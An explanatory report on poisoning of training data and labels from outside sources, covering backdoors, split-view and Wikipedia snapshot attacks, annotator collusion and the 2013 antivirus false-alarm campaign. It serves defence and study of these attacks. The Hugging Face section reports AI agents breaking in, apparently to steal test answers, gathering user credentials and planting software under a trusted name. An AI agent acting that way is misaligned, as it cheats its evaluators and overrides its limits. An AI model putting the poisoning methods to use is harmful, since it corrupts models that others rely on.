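# Poisoned data and labels from outside sources, and what a drop in model performance reveals about them

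## What is data poisoning, and why would a drop in performance point to it?

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data or labels a machine-learning model learns from, to change how the model behaves. In machine learning, a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "spam" for an email, a diagnosis for an X-ray or, for a chatbot, a person's judgement of which of two replies is better.

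Developers rarely produce all of this material themselves. They buy it, copy it from websites, reuse collections that other organisations have published, and pay outside workers to add the labels. Any of these suppliers, or an intruder who gets into their systems, can change what the model learns. A training set may contain millions of examples, far more than a team can read, so security specialists also tell developers to monitor the model's performance. If it gets worse and nobody can explain why, poisoned data is one possible cause. How much a drop reveals depends on what the attacker wanted and how many accidental faults could have had the same effect.

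### A spam filter and its test

Suppose a company wants a spam filter for its office email. It buys 10,000 emails from a data supplier, 3,000 of them junk and 7,000 ordinary. The supplier's workers have given each email a label, "spam" or "legitimate". The developers train the filter on 8,000 of the labelled emails, called the training set, and keep the other 2,000 as a held-out test set. A filter can do well on emails it has already seen by memorising them, so the company tests it on the held-out emails to learn how it will handle new ones.

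After training, the filter sorts the 2,000 test emails, and the developers compare its answers with the labels. The filter catches 570 of the 600 spam emails and lets through 30, which are false negatives. It delivers 1,386 of the 1,400 legitimate emails and blocks 14, which are false positives. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, which here is (570 + 1,386) / 2,000, or 97.8 per cent.

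Accuracy is a crude measure. A filter that blocked nothing would still be right about the 1,400 legitimate emails and score 70 per cent. The two kinds of mistake also differ in seriousness, since an advert in the inbox is a nuisance and a blocked contract may be a disaster. A sensible team therefore records false positives and false negatives separately. In this case, the filter misses 5 per cent of the spam and blocks 1 per cent of the legitimate mail.

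### How a supplier shapes the filter

A simple spam filter counts words. Suppose "invoice" appears in 300 of the 8,000 training emails, and 240 of those 300 are labelled "spam". That is 80 per cent, against 30 per cent for the whole training set, so the filter treats the word as strong evidence of spam. Then one of the supplier's workers changes the label on 180 of the 240 to "legitimate". Only 60 of the 300 are still labelled spam, or 20 per cent, which is below the average for the set. The retrained filter treats "invoice" as weak evidence that an email is legitimate, and fake invoices start to reach the accounts department.

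Poisoning that changes the labels but not the examples is called label flipping. In this case, the text of the emails and the filter's code stayed the same. The poison rate, which is the share of training examples that are poisoned, was 180 in 8,000, or a little over 2 per cent.

More complex models also depend on their examples, though they don't count words. Training adjusts a large number of internal values until the model's answers fit the labels. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do most of their learning by predicting the next word in unlabelled text, so whoever writes the text also supplies the answers the model learns from. Developers later train the model towards the replies that people prefer. In guidelines published with other agencies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also counts the deliberate corruption of user feedback as data poisoning.

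Whoever creates, processes or labels the data therefore has a direct influence on the model's behaviour. *Machine learning principles*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for people who build and run these systems, bases its supply-chain advice on this point. According to the guidance, developers accept the risk because collecting, cleaning and labelling data is expensive, and in practice they often rely on datasets from third parties. The company with the spam filter could have used its own mail, but its staff would have had to read and label thousands of their colleagues' messages, and the filter would have learned only from the kinds of spam the company already received.

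NCSC also warns that outside data may be badly labelled without any ill intent. If the supplier's worker had been tired and had misread those 180 invoices, the counts and the filter would have been the same. Wrong labels that nobody intended are known as label noise. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US NSA issued jointly with partners including the British, Australian and New Zealand cyber security centres, extends the point to third-party data in general, which may be inaccurate by accident or by malice. A fall in accuracy can show that a label is wrong, but not whether somebody meant it to be.

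### What the attacker wants

People poison data for different reasons, and whether a test detects the poisoning depends largely on the reason. According to NCSC, an attack can make a model malfunction on a given input, make it perform worse in general, or give it a backdoor for later use.

Availability poisoning is meant to make a model worse overall. A rival of the company that sells the spam filter might want the filter to block so much legitimate mail, and let through so much spam, that customers turn it off. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a guide for Microsoft's security reviews, calls this indiscriminate poisoning and compares it to a denial-of-service attack, the kind used to take a website offline.

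In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants to change the model's output on a few chosen inputs and doesn't care about the rest. A spammer, for example, may only need his own messages to get through. Marshall and colleagues describe an attacker who submits an antivirus product as a malware sample, so that a detector learns to classify the product as malicious and users lose their protection. The detector may still classify other programs correctly.

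A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The spammer could get the model to classify any message with a certain odd phrase in its footer as legitimate, then add the phrase whenever he liked. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) notes that this manipulation is hard to detect in testing because the model works normally without the trigger.

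The table uses invented figures to show how each attack might look to the developers of the spam filter. In the targeted case, four of the 600 spam emails in the test set happen to be the spammer's own. In the backdoor case, none of the 2,000 emails contains the trigger.

| Training data | Spam caught | Spam missed | Legitimate delivered | Legitimate blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
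| Clean | 570 | 30 | 1,386 | 14 | 97.8% |
| Availability poisoning | 480 | 120 | 1,280 | 120 | 88.0% |
| Targeted poisoning | 566 | 34 | 1,386 | 14 | 97.6% |
| Backdoor | 570 | 30 | 1,386 | 14 | 97.8% |

A fall of almost ten points would alarm anybody, but a fall of 0.2 points should not, because chance differences in which 2,000 emails end up in a test set typically move a score like this one by about a third of a point. The backdoor doesn't change the scores in the table. Availability poisoning is therefore the attack that should lower measured performance, since that is its purpose. With the other two attacks, a visible drop would mostly be a sign that the attacker was careless, since an attacker who wants to keep using a hidden weakness has every reason to leave the score unchanged.

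The Dutch intelligence service, however, lists backdoors separately from poisoning. *Adversarial AI in the cyber domain* (2023), a white paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, does the same and adds that researchers have not yet agreed on a classification. The British grouping, which counts backdoors as poisoning, is more useful for a team that has bought its data, because a backdoor planted through training data arrives with that data, as any other poison would.

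### Where the advice comes from

In February 2023, the Netherlands' General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD) published *AI-systemen*, a short guide for Dutch organisations. It comes from the AIVD's communications-security bureau, which helps the government and vital industries protect secret information. The guide's five principles, in the AIVD's own English wording, are to ensure the quality of the dataset, consider validation of the data, take supply chain security into account, make the model robust against attacks, and make sure that it is auditable.

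The guide's example of poisoning is a spam filter that wrongly classifies malicious links as safe. The AIVD says an attacker can poison data by adding forged data, manipulating existing data, or disrupting the labelling. It adds that the attacker needs write access to at least part of the developer's data. Suppliers have such access to the data they provide, as do the owners of websites that the developer copies. Marshall and colleagues imagine a company that trains its models on oil-futures data from a well-known and trusted site. An attacker who breaks into the site can then poison the company's data at will without attacking the company itself.

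The AIVD tells developers who use outside data to find out how the dataset was created and to avoid depending too heavily on a single source. It warns that a data provider may decide to add other labels, which makes the customer's model less accurate, so developers should monitor continuously and check proactively where they can. It also suggests spot checks of outside data and models for possible errors.

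The AIVD warns that changed labels can hurt accuracy, so developers should watch both the labels and the model. The change need not come from an attacker. A spam filter would also become less accurate if a supplier, without malicious intent, moved newsletters from "spam" to a new label, "promotion". The AIVD does not tell developers to treat an unexplained drop in performance as a sign of poisoning. It also thinks a well-made backdoor is very hard, if not impossible, to discover.

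The AIVD credits the British NCSC as one of its sources and refers readers to the first edition of NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022). NCSC writes there that training on a poisoned dataset can degrade a model's overall performance, while some attacks introduce targeted backdoors instead. For purchased data, it recommends randomised audits, in which the buyer checks the labels on a random sample of examples to estimate how many are wrong.

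In both British editions, NCSC also asks designers to consider what would happen if a model's error rate spiked, and how they would find out, since they can't rely on the model to alert them. It names three possible reasons for a spike: an attack, inputs unlike anything in the training data, and data drift, which is a change over time in the inputs a deployed model receives or in how they relate to the right answers. For example, spammers change their wording every month, so a filter trained on last year's spam will get worse even if nobody tampers with it.

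In 2019, Marshall and colleagues told Microsoft's reviewers to assume that both the training data and its provider are compromised, and gave them questions to ask the team that built the system. One is how the team would know if somebody had poisoned or tampered with its data. Another is whether, if the confidence of the model's output suddenly dropped, the team could find out why and identify the data that caused it. To answer the second question, the team has to reason backwards from a symptom to the training data. But confidence, the probability that a model attaches to its own answer, is not accuracy. A filter trained on flipped labels may assign a high probability to a fake invoice being legitimate, and a team that watched only the confidence scores would not notice the error.

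### From a drop to an inspection

Together, these pieces of advice imply that if a model's performance falls and the team cannot explain why, the training set is suspect, and the team should therefore investigate the data and the people who supplied it. No single piece of advice sets out all of this reasoning.

A drop in performance points to poisoning mainly when it is unexplained, so a team has to look for ordinary explanations first. Drift is a common one, and the NSA and its partners call the decline it causes natural and expected. They offer a rough way to tell drift from an attack, based on how abrupt the change is. NCSC asks for less certainty before someone investigates. For models that go on learning after release, it suggests that developers track the model's recorded details and set a limit for each metric. A person should then check any large departure from the previous version,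 because it may mean anomalous or malicious behaviour.

Treating a drop as a reason to investigate requires much less evidence than accusing a supplier. But NCSC cautions that researchers have tested the techniques for finding poisoned examples mainly in academic settings, and recommends them only as a last resort, for teams that cannot get more trustworthy data. Marshall and colleagues ask whether developers who found a problem could trace it to the moment it entered the dataset. That requires provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and who changed it. If the spam-filter company kept only one merged file of 10,000 emails, it could find the 180 wrong labels and still not know who had put them there.

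Finding the wrong labels would be worthwhile even if nobody had planted them, because the company needs its invoices labelled correctly. As NCSC pointed out in its first edition, the checks that catch deliberate poisoning also find honest mistakes and biases.

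## How can data from outside sources be tampered with?

The spam-filter company bought its emails from one supplier, so it had only one firm to question. More people handle material from the web. Suppose a gardener posts a photograph of an apple on her blog with the caption "an apple from our tree". A research group adds the photograph's web address and caption to a list of several hundred million pictures. Two years later, a company downloads everything on the list and trains a model to match pictures with words.

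| Step | What happens to the photograph | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The gardener posts it with a caption | The gardener, or anyone who gets into her account |
| Curator | The research group lists its address and caption | Members of the group, or an intruder, who can also rewrite captions and add addresses |
| Host | A web server keeps it online after the list comes out | Whoever controls the server or the site's name by then |
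| Download | A program fetches it for the company | The program's authors, or someone who interferes with an unencrypted connection |
| Storage | The company keeps a copy until training starts | Employees, contractors and intruders |

The step at which someone changes the data also determines how many models the change can reach. If the gardener swaps the photograph before the research group finds it, everybody who uses the list gets the swapped photograph, but if an employee swaps the stored copy, only one company gets it.

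Stored copies also change for good reasons, since developers routinely crop and resize pictures. The NSA and its partners therefore advise keeping each altered version as a new entry with a note of the change. They also want developers to check the database's digital certificate before every training run and, if the check fails, to abandon the run and audit the whole database.

### Pictures that change after listing

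*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the curators and the people who wrote the download programs are honest, and examines what an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could still do.

Curators of large picture collections usually publish only web addresses and captions, because storing the pictures would cost too much and distributing copies could breach privacy or copyright. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion pictures, which would fill several hundred terabytes. The list stays the same after publication, but the owner of each address can change the picture it delivers, so someone who downloads it later may not get what the curator saw. Carlini and colleagues call deliberate swaps of this kind split-view poisoning.

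An attacker can tamper with data from a website without breaking into it. Website owners rent their domain names, so if a gardener whose site hosts a picture of an apple stops paying, anyone can rent her domain. The new owner can then answer every request for that picture with a different one, and doesn't need to know when the requests will come.

To find out how much of ten collections an attacker could take over, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain name from two data centres in May and August 2022. They counted a name as expired if all four lookups failed, then checked whether a registrar was offering it for sale. These are their figures for four of the collections:

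| Collection | Released | Pictures | On expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |

For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of any of the ten lists, which for LAION-400M is about 40,000 pictures. Older lists tend to have more dead sites, but new ones can have them too. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 per cent of it for under $1,000, because its curators had spent nearly a year collecting it and some of the first sites they visited had since lapsed.

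An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the collection that links to it. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each collection and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a collection only if it requested at least 90 per cent of the pictures on those domains, including some from each of the six. They recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they answered every request for a picture with an error message instead.

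Researchers used their own copy of LAION-400M to test how an attacker who buys image-hosting domains could affect a model. Such an attacker can replace the images but not their captions, so the researchers looked for captions that already contained the word they wanted. To make the model call an unrelated photograph an apple, for instance, they paired that photograph with 1,000 captions that mentioned apples, which is 0.00025 per cent of the dataset. Across ten different words, the trained model gave the intended wrong answer for 60 per cent of the target photographs. In a second test, they made a safety filter classify harmless photographs as unsafe about 90 per cent of the time.

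Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack, and found none. In CC-3M, one domain had changed both its owner and its pictures, but the new owner was only showing adverts. In LAION-400M, they examined a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. By their measure, 183 million of the dataset's pictures had changed between November 2021 and August 2022, but websites often resize and replace pictures, so a change alone is weak evidence of tampering.

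### Edits timed for a snapshot

Anybody can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. But Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl the live site, and instead publishes regular copies, or snapshots, of the whole encyclopaedia. If a false edit is in an article when the program copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer soon removes it from the website. Timing an edit to land just before an article is copied is called frontrunning.

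When Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia, it was copying its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each copy took nearly a day but started at a published time and went through the articles in a regular order, so the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They allowed another half-hour for uncertainty about the true copying times, which meant a well-timed edit would be copied within an hour. About 32 per cent of the corrections in their sample took longer than an hour.

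From these measurements, they estimated that an attacker could have got false edits to 6.5 per cent of English articles into the snapshot, but they made no edits to test this. They expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users to keep a real attacker well below that share. The NSA and its partners omit this qualification and give 6.5 per cent as the share that malicious actors would be able to poison. The figure is better read as a measure of how predictable the copying was. However, the calculation allows only one attempt per article, and an attacker who cared about a particular page could keep trying.

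Smaller editions of Wikipedia were often easier to poison. Of the 35 other languages that Carlini and colleagues examined, 22 were easier to poison than English. The median estimate was 8.2 per cent and the highest 25.3 per cent. A smaller edition takes less time to copy, so an attacker can more easily predict when an article will be copied. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do, because less other text is available.

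### Which gaps have closed

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten picture collections what they had found. By the final version of their paper, six of the collections, including CC-3M and LAION-400M, came with a hash for each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged, to discard any picture whose hash doesn't match. Using the hashes with this option turned on protects a developer against split-view poisoning in those six collections.

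The hash check is optional because it throws away so much good data. CC-3M originally listed 3.3 million pictures, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, although resizing a picture or saving it in a new format is enough to cause a mismatch. A hash that ignores small changes would keep more pictures, but an attacker can design a picture to fool it.

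When Carlini and colleagues submitted the paper to a security conference, the reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks. After they published the first version of the paper, three more datasets came out without hashes.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, which researchers calculated would protect 89.5 per cent of them from a single malicious edit. It could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. A day's delay would catch about 90 per cent of vandalism, compared with 50 per cent for a five-minute delay. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but in May 2025 the NSA and its partners were still recommending these changes and describing the snapshot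 times as known, so developers can't assume that Wikipedia has fixed the problem.

### Dataset hubs and the Hugging Face intrusion

Developers can avoid dead links and expired domains by downloading a complete copy of a dataset from a hub, a website where people publish datasets for others to use. Hugging Face runs one of the best known. But developers then have to trust the uploader, anyone who has obtained the uploader's access token (a kind of password for programs), and the hub's security.

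In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. On 16 July, before anyone had publicly identified the intruder, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traced the entry to a malicious dataset. One of the company's machines ran the attacker's code when it processed the dataset. The attack targeted Hugging Face's computers and didn't require anyone to train a model on the data, so it wasn't data poisoning.

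But an intruder who gets that far might also alter the data that other people download. Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Later that month, it published a longer timeline (linked in Willison, 2026). The security specialist Schneier (2026) quotes the summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. According to Hugging Face, the agents accessed only five customer datasets, which appeared to be connected with the hacking test and its solutions, and no other customer content or customer-facing datasets were affected. Hugging Face doesn't specify in the summary whether the agents changed those five datasets or only read them.

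Hugging Face believes that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing its answers, and changing somebody else's training examples wouldn't have helped them do that. They had the means to change them, though. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that one agent had found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Agents also published their own datasets and used a public dataset repository to store an encrypted archive they had taken from a private one. OpenAI doesn't say in its account of the intrusion whether the agents altered existing records in other people's datasets.

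Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face found no sign of anyone writing to its database from the machines it had examined, which is narrower than finding that nobody could have. The published evidence therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the hosted datasets are intact. A developer with a copy of a dataset from before July 2026 can compare it with the current one.

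The same agents did manage to replace a trusted file inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI kept a local store of software there so that its test machines wouldn't have to download programs from the internet. The agents got the store to save their own software under the name of a trusted package. A machine that requested the package could then have received the agents' software instead, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. An attacker could do the same to a local store of training data, and developers who requested a file by name would receive the attacker's version.

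Anyone with an account on a hub can upload a bad dataset, without needing to break in. The anonymous post *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset and it stayed up for 6 months* claims that people downloaded one such dataset about 2,400 times before its author reported it in April 2026. The author says they don't know how many models, if any, were trained on it. This unverified story is weak evidence about how common such datasets are.

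### Web text that nobody has vetted

Companies that build language models also use text collected in bulk by crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages automatically. Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages, contains petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data. These pages have no curator to notice a malicious edit and no approved original to compare them with. Large changes don't help identify tampering either, because honest publishers can completely rewrite their pages at any time.

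The NSA and its partners suggest checking whether sources agree. For example, a developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites instead of one. They advise against using crawled data for now if an organisation lacks the resources to check it.

Checking whether sources agree is a reasonable way to test the label on a picture of an apple. It works less well for a claim that few people have written about, because one person can set up many websites that repeat it. The Pravda network, a group of sites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages, does something similar on a large scale. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested that the network's real audience might be language models, since the sites seemed to attract few human readers.

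NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots the following month and reported that they repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Later in 2025, Alyukov and colleagues ran their own tests for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and found that chatbots repeated such claims in only about 5 per cent of answers. They thought the chatbots cited these sites mainly when better sources had written little on the subject.

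Neither test can show that the network poisoned a model. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so they can repeat claims from a page that wasn't in their training data. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on his personal website and ranked himself first. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the story. Despite Schneier's title, live search is a much more likely explanation than training, because a day is very little time for several companies to collect a page, train new models on it and release them. Deleting the page would fix a search problem but wouldn't remove anything that a model had already learned.

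### Sabotage as protest

Some people want to damage models as a protest against companies that take their work or, as they see it, are building something dangerous. Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect text that will make their models malfunction, which this report calls availability poisoning. According to Futurism, a source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major American AI companies. Futurism says the project could in theory damage models if it became large enough. Its launch doesn't show that any model has become worse. Measuring the damage would require training one model with the project's text and another without it, then comparing them.

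Visual artists have had tools of this kind for longer. A team at the University of Chicago released Glaze in 2023 and Nightshade in January 2024. Both change a picture in ways people barely notice. Glaze is meant to stop an image generator from copying an artist's style. Nightshade is meant to teach the generator a wrong association, so that a request for a dog, for example, might produce a cat. Nightshade is closer to targeted poisoning because it aims at particular words in users' requests.

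Unlike Poison Fountain, Nightshade has supporting laboratory results. Shan and colleagues, who developed it, reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt the output for a chosen prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. But they had put the pictures into the training data themselves. An artist who posts an altered picture online doesn't know whether a company will collect it or filter it out. In 2025, Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, a program that detects and removes Nightshade's changes. There is good evidence that Nightshade can affect a model in an experiment, but that evidence can't establish whether it has ever harmed a commercial model.

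### Text written by other models

Developers increasingly have one model write examples for another to learn from, because this is cheaper than paying people. This makes the first model's developers data suppliers too. The NSA and its partners warn that inaccurate data can compromise the models trained on it and any models built on top of those. They advise customers to ask for a formal certificate that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised. Because the certificate covers only known problems, a supplier who hasn't discovered the poison can honestly sign it.

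Reading the generated text may not reveal tampering either. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues had a model with a strong liking for owls write lists containing only numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model also came to favour owls. The effect depended on both models starting out the same, or very nearly the same, so it doesn't apply to all machine-written text. This was an experiment rather than an attack, but it shows that one model can pass on a habit through data that looks harmless to a human checker.

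### Conversations with users

When developers collect users' conversations to improve a model, anyone who can talk to the system can add to the training data, and a group can add a great deal. The NSA and its partners want developers to protect user feedback as carefully as the original training data, and to retest the model whenever they add feedback.

The usual early example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. Tay was supposed to learn from the people who talked to it. Within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users who had exploited a weakness in the system.

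Microsoft's chatbot Tay only partly fits the definition of data poisoning. Users acted deliberately, and if their messages changed how Tay later answered other people, they had corrupted the data it learned from. But users could also tell Tay to repeat what they wrote, and some of its notorious messages were repetitions, which a chatbot can produce without learning anything from them. In its apology, Microsoft did not distinguish these from the messages Tay had learned to produce.

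## How can labels supplied by others be corrupted?

Someone who supplies labels can change a model without writing any of the examples it learns from, unlike Tay's users, who could change the chatbot by writing to it. The spam-filter company got its labels from one supplier's workers, but developers also use other companies' verdicts on the same item, customers' spam reports, people's comparisons of a chatbot's replies and, increasingly, labels from other models.

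Labels can be corrupted in different ways depending on who or what supplies them. A paid worker can deliberately give false labels, and one person can open hundreds of accounts and submit false labels from all of them. Companies can copy each other's verdicts until a mistake looks like a consensus. Someone who compares replies can reward a bad one, and a model that writes labels can make the same mistake on every similar item.

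### Paid annotators

NCSC wants developers to vet annotators, the people paid to label data, according to the harm that wrong labels could do. A team building a cancer detector should therefore check its annotators more thoroughly than a team building a tool to sort holiday photographs. Where vetting isn't feasible, NCSC suggests limiting each person's influence, for example by dividing the dataset so that nobody has access to all of it.

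Suppose the spam filter's supplier had divided the 8,000 training emails at random among ten annotators. The worker who wanted to relabel the 240 spam emails about invoices would have received about 24 of them. If he had relabelled all 24, 216 of the 300 emails containing "invoice" (72 per cent) would still have been labelled spam, and the filter would still have treated the word as a sign of spam. The division has to be random because, if the supplier had sorted the emails by subject first, one annotator might have received every email about invoices.

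A supplier can also give each email to three annotators and keep the answer that at least two of them chose. Suppose each annotator gets 10 per cent of emails wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. The probability that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, and the probability that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The majority is therefore wrong on 2.8 per cent of emails instead of 10 per cent, but the labelling costs three times as much.

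Suppose one of the three annotators votes "legitimate" on every spam email about an invoice. The majority is then wrong whenever at least one of the two honest annotators makes a mistake, which happens 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent of the time. If two of the three agree to vote "legitimate" on these emails, the majority is always wrong.

| Who labels the 240 spam emails about invoices | Majority wrong | Wrong labels |
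|---|---|---|
| Three honest annotators | 2.8% | 7 |
| Two honest annotators and one attacker | 19% | 46 |
| One honest annotator and two colluders | 100% | 240 |
| Three picked at random from 100, of whom 2 collude | 3.8% | 9 |
| Three picked at random from 100, of whom 10 collude | 9.3% | 22 |

In the last two rows, the supplier picks a new group of three annotators for each email. Two colluders in a pool of 100 rarely get the same email, so they rarely control the vote. This protection disappears if the supplier has only three annotators, or if a few people secretly run most of the 100 accounts.

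A supplier might look for bad annotators by counting how often the others outvote each one. This works well against a single attacker, because the two honest annotators outvote him on 81 per cent of the invoices. With two colluders, it makes the honest annotator look like the careless one. If the same three people label all 8,000 emails, the colluders outvote their honest colleague on about 11 per cent of them, while each colluder is outvoted on only about 9 per cent.

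Developers can get round this problem by planting check items, which are examples whose right answers they already know, among the others. Colluders can't outvote those answers. Suppose an annotator's emails include 400 check items, 12 of which are spam about invoices. An honest annotator would get about 40 of the 400 wrong and a colluder about 51, a difference that could be bad luck. But the honest annotator would mislabel about one of the 12 invoice emails and the colluder would mislabel all 12, which is very hard to explain as carelessness. The developer can see this only if the check items include invoice spam and the errors on it are counted separately. Check items also have to look like ordinary work, because an annotator who recognises them can answer them honestly and lie about the rest.

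None of these controls protects a label once the annotators have finished. Anyone who can edit the stored file can change a label, even one that every annotator agreed on. *Development-time threats*, a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends keeping outside data in a separate area with restricted access. For AI agents, it also advises developers to keep a version history of human-feedback datasets, limit who can change them, and have different people write, review and release each change.

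### Break-ins at labelling companies

A labelling company may work for several competing developers, so an intruder there could reach data belonging to all of them. Mercor is a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It confirmed a security breach in April 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by an attack on LiteLLM, free software that connects programs to AI services. A hacking group had planted code in LiteLLM that collected login details.

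Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's questions about the claim. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. The intruders may have seen how Mercor's customers select data, what instructions they give annotators, and how they train their models.

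Neither report describes any change to labels or other training data, so the published evidence points to exposure rather than poisoning. It doesn't establish that the labels are intact, because Mercor's public comments concerned privacy and containing the breach, and an outside firm was still investigating. The stolen material could also help a later attacker. Someone who has read the annotators' instructions knows which mistakes a reviewer will look for. The code in LiteLLM also collected database passwords, some of which might have let an attacker change records as well as read them.

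In June 2025, *Business Insider* reported that another labelling company, Scale AI, had kept confidential project documents for customers such as Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. This was a serious lapse, but it isn't evidence that anyone changed a label.

### Copied verdicts and the antivirus false alarms

Antivirus companies receive far more new files than their staff can examine, so they share suspicious files and their verdicts on them. Many do so through VirusTotal, a Google service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus products on each file and passes them to security companies. Each verdict, "malicious" or "clean", is a label, and a company that copies it doesn't have to analyse the file itself.

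On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began to block harmless programs, including the installer for a Brother printer. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that the error affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Batchelder, Microsoft's director of research on malicious software, later told Reuters that it took him about six hours to find the cause. The printer's code closely resembled a file that Microsoft had already judged malicious, and somebody had made that file by inserting malicious code into a legitimate one.

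Microsoft withdrew its three wrong detections within eight hours, then traced them to hundreds of altered files that had arrived the day before. Whoever made the files had taken clean programs and inserted fragments of the patterns that antivirus products use to recognise malware. Microsoft's automated system classified the result as a disguised threat and generated a rule to detect it. But the rule matched a part of the file that the attacker had not changed, so it also detected the clean original.

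The conference slides *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) report that about 300 such files came through VirusTotal from a sender using Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from. Nobody had ever found these files on a customer's computer, yet many antivirus companies labelled them malicious and passed them on. A second campaign added about 2,000 junk files, starting in late April. Two altered files reached the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that rates antivirus products. A product could lose marks in such a test for correctly ignoring a harmless file, or gain them for having copied the wrong label.

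The attacker changed the files, and the victims' own systems then supplied the wrong labels, so this wasn't label flipping. It may not have been data poisoning in the strict sense either, because Microsoft's system wrote detection rules and the engineers don't explain how much of it learned from examples. But their investigation started with unexplained errors and ended at a shared source of data. A burst of complaints about particular programs alerted them. The software's average performance across all the files it checks might hardly have changed.

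#### The accusation against Kaspersky Lab

Antivirus companies had known for years that they copied one another. In a 2010 experiment, the Russian company Kaspersky Lab told VirusTotal that it regarded some harmless files as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared the files dangerous, according to a presentation by a Kaspersky Lab analyst that Reuters cited. Reuters reports that there were 10 files, while Kaspersky Lab (2015) says 20. Kaspersky Lab made the experiment public and described it as a warning about labelling files without examining them.

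Its Russian competitor Dr.Web ran a similar experiment. Boris Sharov, Dr.Web's chief executive, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a site that covers computer crime, that his company had sent slightly modified clean files to testing laboratories and openly described them as clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway, and a week later about half the products did. Dr.Web never labelled the files malicious, so the experiment shows that a false label can spread even when nobody deliberately lies about a file.

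In August 2015, two anonymous former employees accused Kaspersky Lab of secretly trying for more than a decade to make competitors' products flag harmless files, according to the Reuters report *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015). The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. The former employees said researchers spent weeks or months at a time studying how rival products detected malware, then added bad code to important, widely used files and sent the results anonymously to VirusTotal. They said one motive was anger at smaller companies that copied Kaspersky Lab's work.

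Kaspersky Lab denied all the allegations, called the former employees disgruntled, and said it had also been a victim. It told Reuters that in November 2012 an unknown party had tricked its software into misclassifying files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the games platform Steam. Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the attack on Microsoft. Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit because he thought the real problem was the industry's habit of trusting shared data.

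A later Reuters story, which appeared in the Moscow Times as *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows*, quoted 2009 emails in which the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, seemed to propose using false alarms against AVG. The emails don't confirm that such an attack took place, and Kaspersky Lab said they might not be genuine. Sharov also doubted the original accusation, arguing that the trick can't mislead a company that analyses every file itself. Microsoft's case weakens that argument, because Microsoft did analyse files itself and the trick still misled its automated system. Strong evidence shows that somebody attacked the shared feeds, but no public evidence proves who did it.

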